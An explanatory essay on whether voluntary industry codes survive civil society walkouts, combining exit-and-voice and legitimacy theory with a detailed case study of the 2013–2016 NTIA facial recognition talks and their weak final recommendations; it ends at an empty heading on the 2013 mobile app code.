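# Whether voluntary industry codes survive when civil society groups withdraw from the negotiations

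## How voluntary codes work and what a withdrawal can change

A voluntary code is a set of written rules that companies may adopt but that no statute requires them to adopt. These codes cover subjects such as working conditions in garment factories, logging, alcohol marketing, the use of personal data and the development of artificial intelligence. An industry can write a code alone, but codes are often negotiated in a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society groups and in many cases governments write the rules together. A civil society group is a non-profit organisation that represents a public interest, such as privacy, health or labour rights, rather than an industry or a state.

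A withdrawal is a participant's public decision to stop negotiating or give up membership. In 2015, for example, nine privacy advocates withdrew together from facial recognition talks that the US government had called. Whether a code survives a withdrawal depends largely on what the departing group was contributing and what the companies would face without a code.

### Who takes part, and why

Mena and Palazzo (2012), in *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, treat these initiatives as makers of "soft law", meaning private rules that create no legal obligation and that governments generally do not enforce. They trace the growth of such rules to supply chains that cross many countries, which no single government can fully regulate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Endangered Species* (2017), noted that some organisations call themselves multistakeholder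 although corporations dominate them and use them to keep government regulation away. Others let advocates advise but not take part in decisions.

Companies' reasons for joining include avoiding government regulation, repairing a damaged reputation, securing a supply of raw materials and gaining access to new markets, according to *Multi-stakeholder initiatives* (Van Huijstee, 2012), a guide for civil society groups from the Dutch research centre SOMO. The first two reasons support each other. A company that joins signals to the authorities that a law is unnecessary, and advocates who take part make the signal more believable because they lend their legitimacy to the approach.

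In return, the advocates gain influence over how companies run their core business, often in a field the state has not fully regulated. They contribute staff time and expertise, and they share responsibility for the result. In 2011 a German television documentary accused the conservation group WWF of legitimising destructive farming by sitting on roundtables for soy and palm oil. WWF denied most of the accusations and argued that working with the few companies that control these trades protects more biodiversity than standing aside.

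The convener, often a government agency, calls the parties together and runs the talks. A successful negotiation gives it a result without legislation. This carries a danger that van Huijstee calls crowding out, in which the initiative takes over the government's role when it should only complement it.

The parties bargain from unequal positions. Van Huijstee compares these talks with wage bargaining, where both sides usually have a clear interest in an agreement, so a union can leave the talks for a time without losing its place. A company that finds one advocacy group too confrontational can often work with another. A milder organisation may therefore replace a group that withdraws, and the code then keeps at least the appearance of broad support.

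### How a promise becomes enforceable

Many initiatives can sanction a company that breaks their rules by withdrawing its certificate or membership, or by exposing it publicly. How well these sanctions work depends on who checks compliance. Mena and Palazzo rate self-monitoring low because a company can report falsely on itself, and they expect more compliance where independent organisations do the monitoring. Some of these organisations are civil society groups, such as SAVE in India, which interviews garment workers away from their factories so that the Fair Wear Foundation, a European labour initiative, can check its audit results. If a group that does this work withdraws, the code loses part of its enforcement as well as a member.

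Breaking a voluntary promise can also have legal consequences, and the best-known mechanism is in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. A company's public claim to follow a code may meet this definition if the company does not follow it. The FTC can investigate and bring a complaint. These cases commonly end in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company for years, and breaching it can bring civil penalties.

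This power does not depend on who wrote the code. If every advocate has left, a company's public promise to follow the text is as enforceable as before, and the advocates can still send the Commission evidence of a breach. But a vague code is hard to break, and the Commission cannot enforce even a finished code if no company has publicly adopted it.

### Four measures of durability

To ask whether a code "survived" is to ask several things at once, and the answers can differ. Durability here has four parts:

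- Completion: the parties, or those who remained, finished and published a text.
- Institution: the body that runs the code still exists and still does its work.
- Adoption: companies have signed the code or publicly declared that they follow it, in numbers that matter for the industry.
- Strength of rules: the obligations are still as demanding as they were, or as they were going to be, before the withdrawal.

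A code's text can be completed without anyone signing it, and an institution can continue for decades while its rules fail to keep up with the problem. A code can also last without changing anything, so its impact is a separate question from its survival. *Multi-stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, a review of 293 articles, also distinguishes the institutionalisation of such initiatives from their impact.

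Forest certification shows that an industry code can spread widely while its standards are still weak and without its critics taking part in the negotiations. It also shows that those critics can still raise its standards from outside, if slowly. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) grew out of talks between advocacy groups and companies. The American Forest & Paper Association, an industry body, founded a rival, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). According to Mena and Palazzo, the FSC covered 131 million hectares of forest at the beginning of 2011 and the SFI 72 million, though the SFI had more certified forest inside the United States. The SFI began with companies monitoring themselves, and Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network attacked it from outside. After about ten years it had nearly caught up with the FSC in openness and decision-making, though independent monitoring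 remained optional.

Adoption and strength can also conflict. Van Huijstee gives the example of IOI, a large palm oil producer and a member of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. A 2011 Dutch documentary reported that IOI owned a plantation on illegally claimed land in Malaysia. The roundtable then suspended certification of the company's new plantations but did not cancel the rest. Without IOI, the scheme would have covered much less of the market, and IOI could probably have sold its oil to buyers who did not ask for a certificate.

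### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) supplies the usual terms for departures. People dissatisfied with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). One of the economist Albert Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian railways. As Lowenstein (2025) retells it, their poor service produced no clamour for reform because the most disgruntled freight customers had moved to private truckers. Hirschman concluded that voice suffers most when the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members leave.

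The groups that withdraw from negotiations over a voluntary code are likely to be the most demanding, and those who remain may accept a weaker code.

But unlike a freight customer, who escapes bad trains by switching to trucks, a privacy group that leaves a negotiation still has to live with the resulting code, as do the people it speaks for. It therefore has good reason to keep arguing, and it can explain publicly why it left on the day it walks out. Hirschman saw something similar in the hippies of the 1960s, whose exit from ordinary society was so spectacular that it came close to voice.

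Hirschman's later article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), explains why the reasons matter. Silent exit shows at most that somebody is unhappy, whereas voice gives detailed information about what is wrong. Hirschman also expected disputes with a strong public interest to favour voice, and cited a study of university shareholders that recommended selling objectionable shares only after attempts to change the company had failed. By that standard, civil society groups should withdraw only after trying and failing to change the code through negotiation.

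However, the option to leave has to exist from the start. In Lowenstein's summary, easy exit weakens voice, but voice depends on exit being possible. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, expresses this mathematically. In the model, an organisation's leaders can prevent a damaging exit by choosing a suitable policy, and members who have a voice receive a share of what everyone gains by avoiding it. A threat to leave is therefore worth no more than the loss that leaving would cause. Once the group has left, that bargain is over, and any further influence has to come from outside.

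Van Huijstee similarly advises groups to decide before joining what would count as failure, and to seriously consider leaving if companies are using the initiative as insurance against bad publicity. She also thinks groups outside an initiative can help those inside, since campaigners often supply the pressure that gets companies to negotiate. Members of the Dutch Soy Coalition split these roles, with some joining companies in a roundtable on responsible soy and others publicly criticising both the companies and the roundtable. One group's withdrawal might therefore help the code, provided that someone still inside can use the outside pressure to get better rules.

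### Legitimacy from participation and from results

When an advocate leaves, the companies mostly risk losing legitimacy, which Mena and Palazzo divide into two kinds. Input legitimacy is the extent to which people regard the rules as justified because of how they were made, and output legitimacy is the extent to which the rules solve the problem. They judge input legitimacy by inclusion of the people affected, procedural fairness, an orientation towards consensus, and transparency. They judge output legitimacy by coverage (how many companies the rules bind), efficacy (whether the rules fit the problem), and enforcement.

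A walkout immediately damages the input side, because the talks become less inclusive and it is harder for anyone to claim a consensus. The output side need not change at first, because the text and the signatories stay the same. It may be damaged later if companies decide that the code no longer earns them enough credit, or if nobody replaces a group that helped to monitor it.

A departure can even make a code easier to finish because fewer objections remain, though the resulting text may not be a good one. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues, in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, argue that input and output legitimacy may be in tension, since input legitimacy requires the representation of organisations with very different interests. Mena and Palazzo make the same point with the American apparel talks of the 1990s, which unions and some advocacy groups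 left after the parties failed to agree on living wages and on freedom of association in China.

Gombert and Ruehle (2024) argue in *Beyond Black and White* that Mena and Palazzo's framework blurs two kinds of legitimacy. An institution has descriptive legitimacy when people believe it is legitimate, and normative legitimacy when it meets justified standards, whatever people believe. The objection seems right, and the distinction matters for withdrawals. If advocates leave because companies have controlled the negotiation from the beginning, the process was already unfair before they left, and their exit mainly lets the public see it. But a group may also leave a fair process because it lost an argument. Public confidence may then fall just as far, with much less justification.

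### Fallbacks, and a worked example

The fallback is whatever applies to the companies if the talks produce no code, which could be an existing law, a threatened law or nothing. It determines how much each side loses if the talks fail. If the fallback is nothing, companies can let the talks collapse and lose little, while advocates who leave may get no rules at all. If a strict law already applies, advocates may prefer it to a lenient code and lose little by leaving.

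A penalty default is a fallback deliberately made unattractive to a party to give it a reason to negotiate. The idea comes from contract law, where a court can fill a gap in a contract with a term that one side dislikes, which encourages that side to write its own term beforehand. A government does the same when it announces that a severe rule will apply unless the industry has agreed a code by a certain date, but this works only if the companies believe the announcement.

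A simple calculation brings these ideas together. It is an illustration, and the numbers describe no real company. Suppose that signing the code spares a company the risk of a law. It then signs if

cost of the code < (chance of a law × cost of that law) + reputational value of signing.

In this example, the code costs a company 10. There is a 20% chance of a law that would cost it 30, so the expected cost of the fallback is 6. Signing alongside respected advocates brings a reputational benefit worth 6. The table shows this starting position and three things that could follow a withdrawal.

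| Situation | Cost of code | Expected cost of a law | Reputational value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates take part | 10 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 6 | Signs (12 against 10) |
| Advocates leave, nothing else changes | 10 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 1 | Does not sign (7 against 10) |
| Advocates leave, a law becomes likelier | 10 | 40% × 30 = 12 | 1 | Signs (13 against 10) |
| Advocates leave, companies weaken the code | 6 | 20% × 30 = 6 | 1 | Signs (7 against 6) |

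With the reputational value down to 1, the company will sign the original code only if the chance of a law rises above 30%. A walkout might raise it that far if it alarms legislators, but not if nobody notices. In the last row the code also survives, but only because the companies have made it cheaper to comply with, so it meets the test for adoption but not for strength.

The same figures can be used to value the threat to leave. If the company expects no change in the law, it will accept a stricter code costing up to 12 to keep the advocates; above that, it does better with no code. If it expects their departure to double the chance of a law, its best option once they leave is to sign the original code at a net cost of 9 (the 10 it pays less 1 gained in reputation). A stricter code costing 15 would have the same net cost if the advocates stayed, because the company would gain 6 in reputation.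 Because the company's best alternative differs between the two cases, the advocates can use the threat to gain up to 2 in extra obligations in the first and up to 5 in the second.

A real company's decision also depends on what other companies do. Mena and Palazzo point out that each new member makes staying out more of a competitive disadvantage, so a withdrawal that scares off one prominent early signatory may keep several others out too. A company that signed years ago is easier to keep, because it has already spent much of what the code costs. If only 4 of the original 10 still lies ahead, benefits of 7 are enough to keep it in, even though they would not have persuaded it to join.

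## The US facial recognition talks, 2013 to 2016

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, convened the talks that nine privacy advocates left in 2015. The Obama administration had drawn up a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles that Congress had not made law, and NTIA was to get companies and advocates to turn the principles into codes for particular technologies. NTIA announced on 3 December 2013 that its second round would aim at a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct" for the commercial use of facial recognition, according to its log of the talks, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. The Federal Trade Commission would be able to enforce the code against companies that publicly adopted it.

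Facial recognition software measures a face in a photograph or video and stores the measurements as a template, often called a faceprint. It can compare a new image with one stored template to confirm that people are who they claim to be, or search a whole database to identify a stranger. Simpler software detects a face or estimates a person's age and sex without identifying anyone. Much of the argument in the talks was about which of these uses the code should cover and whether companies had to ask people's permission first.

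### Eleven meetings and two rival proposals

The participants met eleven times between 6 February 2014 and 11 June 2015. Much of the early work was educational. A Federal Trade Commission official presented the agency's best practices, and the French data protection authority explained on a conference call what European regulators were doing.

A dispute about scope began at the second meeting. NTIA wanted to cover only commercial uses. The trade news site Next TV reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer privacy group, replied that commercial and government uses were too intertwined to separate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had joined the talks largely because of this connection. EFF said the FBI's standard warrant to social media companies already covered every image a user had uploaded or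 been tagged in, and that the FBI might request faceprints next.

In May 2014 the ACLU submitted its proposal, *An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition*. It would require a company to get informed, written and specific consent before storing anyone's faceprint, or even a photograph kept for recognition. The company would need consent again for each new use and for any sale or sharing. People could see, correct and delete their data. The company would keep an audit trail with the date, place and proof of consent for each faceprint, and the government could obtain the data only with a warrant. The framework would also ban using the software to determine race, religion, sex, disability or age. The ACLU added that no voluntary code could fully protect people without legislation.

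The International Biometrics & Identification Association (IBIA), a trade group for the makers of these systems, presented a competing text in June 2014 and revised it in August. IBIA (2014) let companies make most choices according to each application and its risks. Whether people could opt in or out depended on the setting. Social media users could easily tick a box, but IBIA argued that entering an office building amounted to opting in and that anything else was impractical there. It also gave the example of a shop worried about shoplifting.

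Even so, IBIA's text recommended that companies state how long they kept the data, limit its use to a declared purpose, encrypt it and undergo periodic independent audits. These recommendations did not satisfy the advocates. That June, Jeff Chester, director of the Center for Digital Democracy, was already complaining that lobbyists who did not want consumer privacy protected were running the process, according to Next TV's *CDD, ACLU Troubled By Facial Recognition Guidelines*.

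The working drafts showed both sides' wording, with alternatives in square brackets. In the draft of 22 July 2014 (NTIA, 2014), the ACLU wanted to say that a company "must" describe its policies, while IBIA proposed "should". The ACLU also wrote that a company must keep data securely, while advertising, research and internet trade groups proposed various wordings based on "reasonable" measures. The Marketing Research Association proposed counting the storage of face images "as proprietary vectors" as a form of encryption, which might have let a company meet an encryption rule merely by using its own data format.

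The draft of 6 November, also from NTIA (2014), contained the same brackets on storage, security and deletion. The participants had made some progress on definitions. They now distinguished detecting a face from sorting people into demographic categories, and the draft suggested that detection alone should carry no obligations. But in more than three months, they had settled almost nothing about what a company had to do.

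### The consent dispute

Two questions were still open after the December 2014 meeting, according to an NTIA email described in Broadcasting & Cable's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*. One was whether to make an exception for preventing fraud and theft. The other was whether the default for all other uses should be opt-out, which lets a company use facial recognition until the person objects, or opt-in, which requires the person's agreement first.

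The next meeting was on 11 June 2015. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Senate privacy counsel who directed the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, described the bargaining in Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*. He said the advocates had proposed a general opt-in rule with exceptions, then offered a narrower rule when the industry side could not agree. The industry side could not agree to the narrower rule either.

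At a minimum, the privacy advocates wanted agreement that a company unknown to a passer-by would need her permission to track her along a public street and identify her by name using facial recognition. They did not get it. CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards* reported that the privacy groups left the meeting early.

The case was well chosen because IBIA's reasons for doing without consent do not apply to a passer-by who has not entered anyone's building and is not suspected of theft. IBIA had a fair point against a rule as broad as the one the ACLU proposed in 2014, since a shop cannot realistically ask a known shoplifter for permission to recognise him. But by June 2015 the advocates were offering exceptions, and the exception for fraud and theft was a separate item on the agenda.

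A better argument for the industry's refusal is that companies cannot ask passers-by for consent before scanning their faces, so an opt-in rule for the street would in practice ban them from identifying strangers there. Trade groups might reasonably have feared that accepting this ban would later lead to bans in shops and stadiums, which would explain their caution but give passers-by no reason to accept the refusal.

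### The withdrawal and the replies

On 16 June 2015, nine advocates announced that they were leaving the talks. Eight came from the ACLU, EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Center for Digital Democracy, the Consumer Federation of America, Common Sense Media, Consumer Action and Consumer Watchdog. The ninth, Bedoya, signed in his own name. In their joint statement, which EFF published, they described themselves as all the privacy advocates who had taken part in the full process.

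The advocates who withdrew argued that biometric data needs special care because people can change a password but not the dimensions of their face. In recent meetings, they wrote, industry participants had been "unable to agree on any concrete scenario" in which companies should need permission. The advocates considered this position out of line with consumer expectations, existing company practice and state law. Illinois and Texas required consent, and by a count quoted in The Intercept, this gave one in eight Americans a legal right to biometric privacy. The advocates also hoped that their exit would lead to a review of whether multistakeholder talks could protect privacy at all. In Hirschman's terms, they combined exit with a great deal of voice, after 16 months of trying to change the text from inside the talks.

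NTIA said it was disappointed but thought the process had made good progress, partly because of "substantial, constructive contributions" from privacy advocates and others. Many participants wanted to continue and were setting up a working group, and NTIA would keep holding meetings open to anyone. The law firm Hunton reported that the group would address consent and anti-fraud uses and draft a proposal before the next public meeting in July.

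Carl Szabo, policy counsel of NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google and Facebook, made most of the industry's public case. He acknowledged the disagreement about consent but told CIO that the talks had achieved a lot on other issues and that the participants were nearly ready to "start putting pen to paper". He said that every standard under negotiation limited business in some way and that the final text would need compromise from both sides. In NetChoice's *Privacy Groups Boycott Administration’s Facial Recognition Talks*, he also said he hoped everyone could agree that a code would improve privacy whoever wrote it. EFF quoted an unnamed industry participant who expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and control over data sharing.

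Szabo's argument has some force, because a modest code can protect people who would otherwise have nothing, and most Americans lived in states without a biometric law. But it depends on companies doing more under the code than they already did. Szabo also did not contradict the advocates on the central point, since he did not claim that the two sides had agreed on even one use that needed permission.

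The advocates explained the deadlock in different ways. Bedoya did not blame NTIA. The Register's *In your face, US citizens! Govt can’t save you from corporate eyes* (2015) reported his observation that most industry representatives worked for trade associations. An association can refuse everything because it has no product to boycott, while a company that abuses its customers' facial data may lose business. Leading companies generally left facial recognition off until a customer turned it on, he told CIO, and their associations were demanding more freedom than the members used.

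The theory is plausible but incomplete, because Bedoya himself reports that the representatives of Facebook and Microsoft also rejected the advocates' proposal. Grant (2015) gave a simpler reason in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, written on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America. She called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to accept anything that might restrict their current or future business. That would explain why a company that already asked for permission might refuse to promise to keep asking.

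Grant's explanation also fits what companies would have faced without a code. No federal law specifically governed facial recognition. The administration had proposed privacy legislation, but the Republican Congress was unlikely to pass it. The state laws applied whether or not the talks succeeded, so the companies had very little to lose if the talks failed. In *When the Default Is No Penalty*, a law review article on the NTIA talks, Kaminski (2016) argues that the process lacked a penalty default. Companies might even have regarded the talks as the penalty, since they could only add obligations where none existed.

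### Negotiating without the advocates

The talks resumed on 28 July 2015. NTIA's *Agenda* (2015) listed two drafts for discussion, one from IBIA and one from NetChoice, with the aim of moving towards "a Single Draft Code of Conduct". NetChoice called the meeting "extremely productive" (Biometric Update, *Netchoice calls NTIA facial recognition meeting “extremely productive”*).

NetChoice's draft, *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*, was in some respects more like a code than anything that followed. It defined when a company was "in compliance". Under the draft, people should have "meaningful control" over the sharing of their data, and anyone the software kept out of somewhere should be able to challenge the result. It also contained an exception for news, politics and other matters of public interest, with a footnote crediting free speech concerns that the ACLU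 and Bedoya had raised. The advocates had therefore influenced at least this part of the draft, although the Interactive Advertising Bureau had proposed nearly the same exception in 2014. The section on protecting information contained only a note to add language, even though data security was among the subjects on which the unnamed industry participant had expected consensus.

The next public meeting took place eight months later, on 29 March 2016. Eggerton wrote in *Facing Up to Face Recognition, Privacy* that the civil society groups were "notable for their absence". Chester accused the Commerce Department of convening an industry-dominated group in which lobbyists wrote deliberately vague proposals.

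The last meeting took place on 15 June 2016, nearly a year after the withdrawal. NTIA's *Agenda* (2016) lists a presentation of the draft by Szabo and an IBIA representative, followed by a discussion of "possible consensus". Those present agreed to end the process. NTIA's log records a consensus among "a group of stakeholders", which does not imply that everyone who had taken part agreed.

### The text of June 2016

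The participants published their agreement as NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. The term "code of conduct", which NTIA used in its original announcement, does not appear in the title or the text.

In three pages, the document uses the word "encouraged" nine times to describe what companies should do, and it never uses "must". The preamble leaves implementers to find "the most appropriate way" to apply each guideline, on the grounds that detailed practices are not feasible across so many uses. A company that publicly adopted the document would therefore have made very few promises that a regulator could later show it had broken.

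The recommendations exclude software that only counts visitors or estimates their age and sex. They also exclude "security applications", which include loss prevention and anything else meant to detect or prevent shoplifting, fraud or other malicious or criminal activity. The recommendations therefore do not apply to a shop that scans every customer at the door to look for past shoplifters, even though nearly all the faces it scans belong to innocent people. Exempting all security applications settled the first of the questions left open in December 2014.

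The transparency section encourages companies to publish a policy on how they collect, store and use face templates. The policy should describe foreseeable purposes and how long the company keeps data, "if applicable". If the company lets people review, correct or delete their templates, the policy should explain how, but nothing encourages the company to let them. The section also encourages companies to post a notice on premises they control saying that facial recognition is in use.

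The next section, on data management, is where a consent requirement would have belonged, but it only encourages companies to "consider" several factors before they start. The first is whether enrolment is voluntary or involuntary. Others include the risks to the person, reasonable consumer expectations, and whether the data may be used to decide someone's access to a job, credit, housing or healthcare. The section gives no advice on what to do after considering them, so a company that weighed the factors and then enrolled everyone involuntarily would have followed the recommendation.

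The document encourages a company that identifies individuals to give them "the opportunity to control" only whether it shares their template with an unaffiliated third party that does not already have the information. The definition of an unaffiliated third party excludes companies under common ownership, suppliers of related products or services, and other users of the company's products. A social network could therefore pass templates to a sister company, or to a contractor that runs its matching software, without offering any choice. The document does not define "control", so an opt-out setting deep in a menu might be enough.

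The security section has the firmest wording. Companies "should" run a programme of reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards, in proportion to their size and the sensitivity of the data. The data quality section encourages them to maintain the "integrity" of templates, which a footnote explains as assurance that the company creating the data is trusted. This has little to do with whether the software identifies people correctly. Companies are also encouraged to give consumers a way to contact them with complaints.

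The recommendations allow the advocates' test case, in which a company unknown to a passer-by films her on a public street, makes a template of her face, finds her name in a database and records where she goes, all without asking her anything. The recommendation on notices does not apply, because the company does not control the street. The company can follow the others by publishing a policy on a website she has no reason to visit, considering her expectations, protecting the data properly, letting her control its sale to outsiders and providing an email address.

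### What changed between the drafts

The final text lacks nearly everything the ACLU wanted, which is unsurprising because the industry had resisted much of it before the advocates withdrew. It is more useful to compare the final text with the industry's own earlier proposals. The table compares IBIA's text of August 2014 with the one it brought to the first meeting after the withdrawal, IBIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015), the joint draft dated 24 March 2016 that NTIA posted, and the final text.

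| Subject | IBIA, August 2014 | IBIA, July 2015 | Draft, March 2016 | Final, June 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opting in | Depends on the use, with examples | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Counting people, estimating age | General notice | General notice | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |
| Purpose | State it and keep to it | State it and keep to it | State it | Describe foreseeable purposes or examples |
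| Limit on collecting data | Explain its relevance to the purpose | Explain its relevance to the purpose | Only what is reasonably necessary for services or business aims | None |
| Seeing one's own data | Way to request a record | Way to request a record | Way to request information | None |
| Correcting data | Way to correct it | Way to correct it | Way to correct it | Explain how, if the company allows it |
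| Encryption | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The text hardly weakened in the first six weeks. IBIA's July 2015 draft repeated most of its proposal from the year before but left out the discussion of opting in. The large cuts came later. By March 2016 the text no longer covered audits or encryption. The draft of 1 May 2016, also posted by NTIA, lacked the remaining provisions on collecting, seeing and correcting data and was almost identical to the final version.

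NTIA also posted a marked-up copy of the March draft, which shows some of the reasoning. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which represents electronics companies, preferred limits on data use to limits on the data itself, and asked to delete the section on collecting only necessary data. The final text has no such section. The later versions also omit a line in the markup about disclosing how a company responds to requests from domestic and foreign police.

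Some changes made the text stricter. CTA suggested the firmer wording on security, based on a Federal Trade Commission formula, and the drafters copied it so directly that the final document still has the stray closing quotation mark from CTA's comment. The factor about jobs, credit and housing was also added during this period. CTA even found "control" over sharing too vague and proposed "consent to" instead, but the drafters kept "control".

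It is hard to establish how much the withdrawal contributed to the weakening of the code. It probably changed little on consent, because the industry had refused to move on that while the advocates were still taking part. The withdrawal is more likely to have mattered for audits, encryption and access to data. IBIA, an industry association, had proposed all of these itself, and an advocate in the negotiations could have asked why they were being dropped. But no other trade group had agreed to IBIA's document, and merging it with NetChoice's thinner draft might have removed these provisions anyway. The advocates' absence made the cuts easier, but the drafts do not show that the advocates would have prevented them by staying.

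### Statements at the close

In a statement printed in Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*, NTIA thanked the participants for "the first ever nationwide guidance" on responsible commercial use of the technology. It repeated that such processes are strongest when all interested parties take part. The trade groups were more enthusiastic. Szabo thought the result proved that "stakeholders from different worlds" could agree on guidelines, although NetChoice and IBIA had presented the draft and the consumer groups had boycotted the meetings. He also said this was by no means the end of facial recognition guidelines. The Software & Information Industry Association and CTA welcomed the document, and IBIA (2016) endorsed it as a way to reassure the public.

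Six of the nine groups that had left in 2015, joined by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and U.S. PIRG, signed a joint response, the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016). They wrote that the text was not worthy of the name "best practices" and confirmed their decision to withdraw. They objected that companies need only "consider" the risks, with no guidance on how to evaluate them, and that the text did not define "control". They also pointed out that a company could use the technology to aim marketing at groups of young children without being encouraged to follow even these weak principles. They considered the document useful only as evidence that the country needed privacy laws.

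The Center for Democracy & Technology, which both works with technology companies and criticises them, also issued a statement. In an interview for *Tech Industry’s Facial Recognition Plan Bashed by Privacy Groups* (Roberts, 2016), its privacy specialist Michelle De Mooy disputed the word "consensus". She called the guidelines "vague" and "toothless" and said that the working group had never tried to bring the public interest groups back. NTIA had left the meetings open to them, but they had no reason to return while the industry's position on consent was unchanged. De Mooy hoped that the groups' exclusion would now make Congress take an interest, and said that the states were providing the most active oversight in the meantime.

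## What became of the facial recognition code, and of two codes from the same agency

The participants who stayed in NTIA's facial recognition talks finished a code in June 2016. Coverage of its release named organizations that supported the code but none that had adopted it. The trade associations quoted in Biometric Update's *NTIA finalizes commercial facial recognition code of conduct* praised the code without committing any member company to it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau told Next TV only that 28 months of talks had left it "better informed" and that it looked forward to more conversation.

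### Adoption and enforcement

*The Future of Facial Recognition Is Not Fully Known* (Wright, 2019), a law review note on facial recognition in shops, described the document's usefulness as still unclear three years later. In July 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the commercial use of the technology. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) listed the NTIA text among the voluntary frameworks of eight organisations and stressed that companies did not have to follow any of them. Neither GAO's discussion of these frameworks nor the coverage from 2016 identifies a company that publicly adopted the text or a regulator that relied on it. The text probably had little or no uptake, although a company may have borrowed parts of it for a privacy policy without saying so.

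GAO also found that NTIA had missed its original goal of a binding agreement among all stakeholders, "in part because several privacy groups withdrew". The finding is more credible because GAO had interviewed groups that left, including the ACLU, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology, and groups that stayed, including IBIA and the Interactive Advertising Bureau. But the dispute that drove the privacy groups out was already blocking an agreement, so the finding does not show that their withdrawal was the root cause.

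In July 2019 the FTC acted on other grounds, imposing a $5 billion penalty on Facebook, partly over facial recognition. It alleged that Facebook had implied to about 60 million users that they could turn the feature on, when it was already on by default. The FTC said this violated a 2012 order against misleading users about their privacy settings. The case rested on Facebook's claim about a setting, which was much more definite than anything in the NTIA text.

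In December 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of past shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable precautions. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years. The FTC relied on its power over unfair practices, which applies even if a company has promised nothing. The NTIA text did not cover Rite Aid's use of the technology, because it excludes security applications.

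### Where consent became a rule

Nearly all of the frameworks that GAO compared, including several from industry, discussed the need to notify consumers and obtain their consent. A framework could discuss consent without requiring it, and GAO did not report that they all required opt-in consent. Even so, consent, the subject that the NTIA participants could not agree on, had become a normal part of voluntary privacy codes within about four years.

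The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation whose members include companies and foundations, published its principles in September 2018. They call for express consent by default before a company enrols a person for recognition. IBIA's July 2015 draft for NTIA had not mentioned opting in, but in its August 2019 principles IBIA said that companies should convey notice and consent in brief, ordinary language, and that lengthy fine print did not count. It also called for encrypting raw biometric data, which the final NTIA text did not mention. An industry association was therefore willing to recommend in its own document some of what the joint text lacked.

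One of the organisations whose advocates had withdrawn also tried writing a code. In December 2018, Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology, which Alvaro Bedoya directed when he withdrew, launched the Safe Face Pledge with the Algorithmic Justice League, a group concerned with the harms of AI. Signatories were to check that customers did not use their products for secret government surveillance, and to support independent tests for bias.

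All of these codes were voluntary. Only certain states made consent a legal duty, beginning with Illinois in 2008. Wright traces the Illinois law to the failure of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint. When it filed for bankruptcy in 2007, its main asset was a large collection of customers' fingerprints. The Illinois law requires companies to give notice and get written consent before they collect biometric data, and it lets people sue companies directly. Texas also requires notice and consent, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general. GAO counted Washington, which passed its law in 2017, as the third state with a consent requirement.

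Companies paid large settlements under these laws. Facebook announced a proposed $550 million settlement of an Illinois class action in January 2020, and a federal court approved $650 million the next year. In 2022, Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle Illinois claims over face grouping in Google Photos. Texas then obtained $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in July 2024 and $1.375 billion from Google in May 2025, although the Google settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing.

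The Illinois law changed what companies offered as well as what they paid. Industry representatives told GAO that state laws like it had kept companies from testing or offering biometric products in those states, and Wright cites Google's decision to withhold certain features from Illinois. The industry sees this as a drawback of the law, with some reason, since people in Illinois lost products they might have wanted.

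Wright doubts that consent protects people much, because few read privacy policies and a shopper may not know that a camera is recognising her. This is a good objection where a person clicks "agree" to get an app, but it is much weaker for the advocates' test case of a stranger tracked along a public street, where a consent rule amounts to a ban.

In 2025, people's legal protection still depended on where they lived. Colorado began requiring consent for biometric data that July. In 2024, Illinois had limited damages so that repeated scans of one person no longer multiplied the sum owed, but it kept its consent rule. Congress had passed no general law on commercial facial recognition by the end of 2025, although GAO had been urging it to strengthen consumer privacy law since 2013.

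Very little of this can have resulted from the withdrawal. The Illinois and Texas laws already existed, and so did the 2012 order behind the FTC's penalty. The first Illinois suit against Facebook was filed in April 2015, two months before the advocates left. Washington's law and the new voluntary frameworks came afterwards, but the technology was also spreading quickly. GAO counted 631 US patents related to facial recognition in 2015 and 1,497 in 2019, and wider use would have increased pressure for rules whatever had happened at NTIA.

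The withdrawal may also have helped because, if the advocates had signed a weak code, trade groups could have cited their support when asking state legislatures to hold back. This is a reasonable guess, but no event in the record confirms it.

### The mobile app code of 2013

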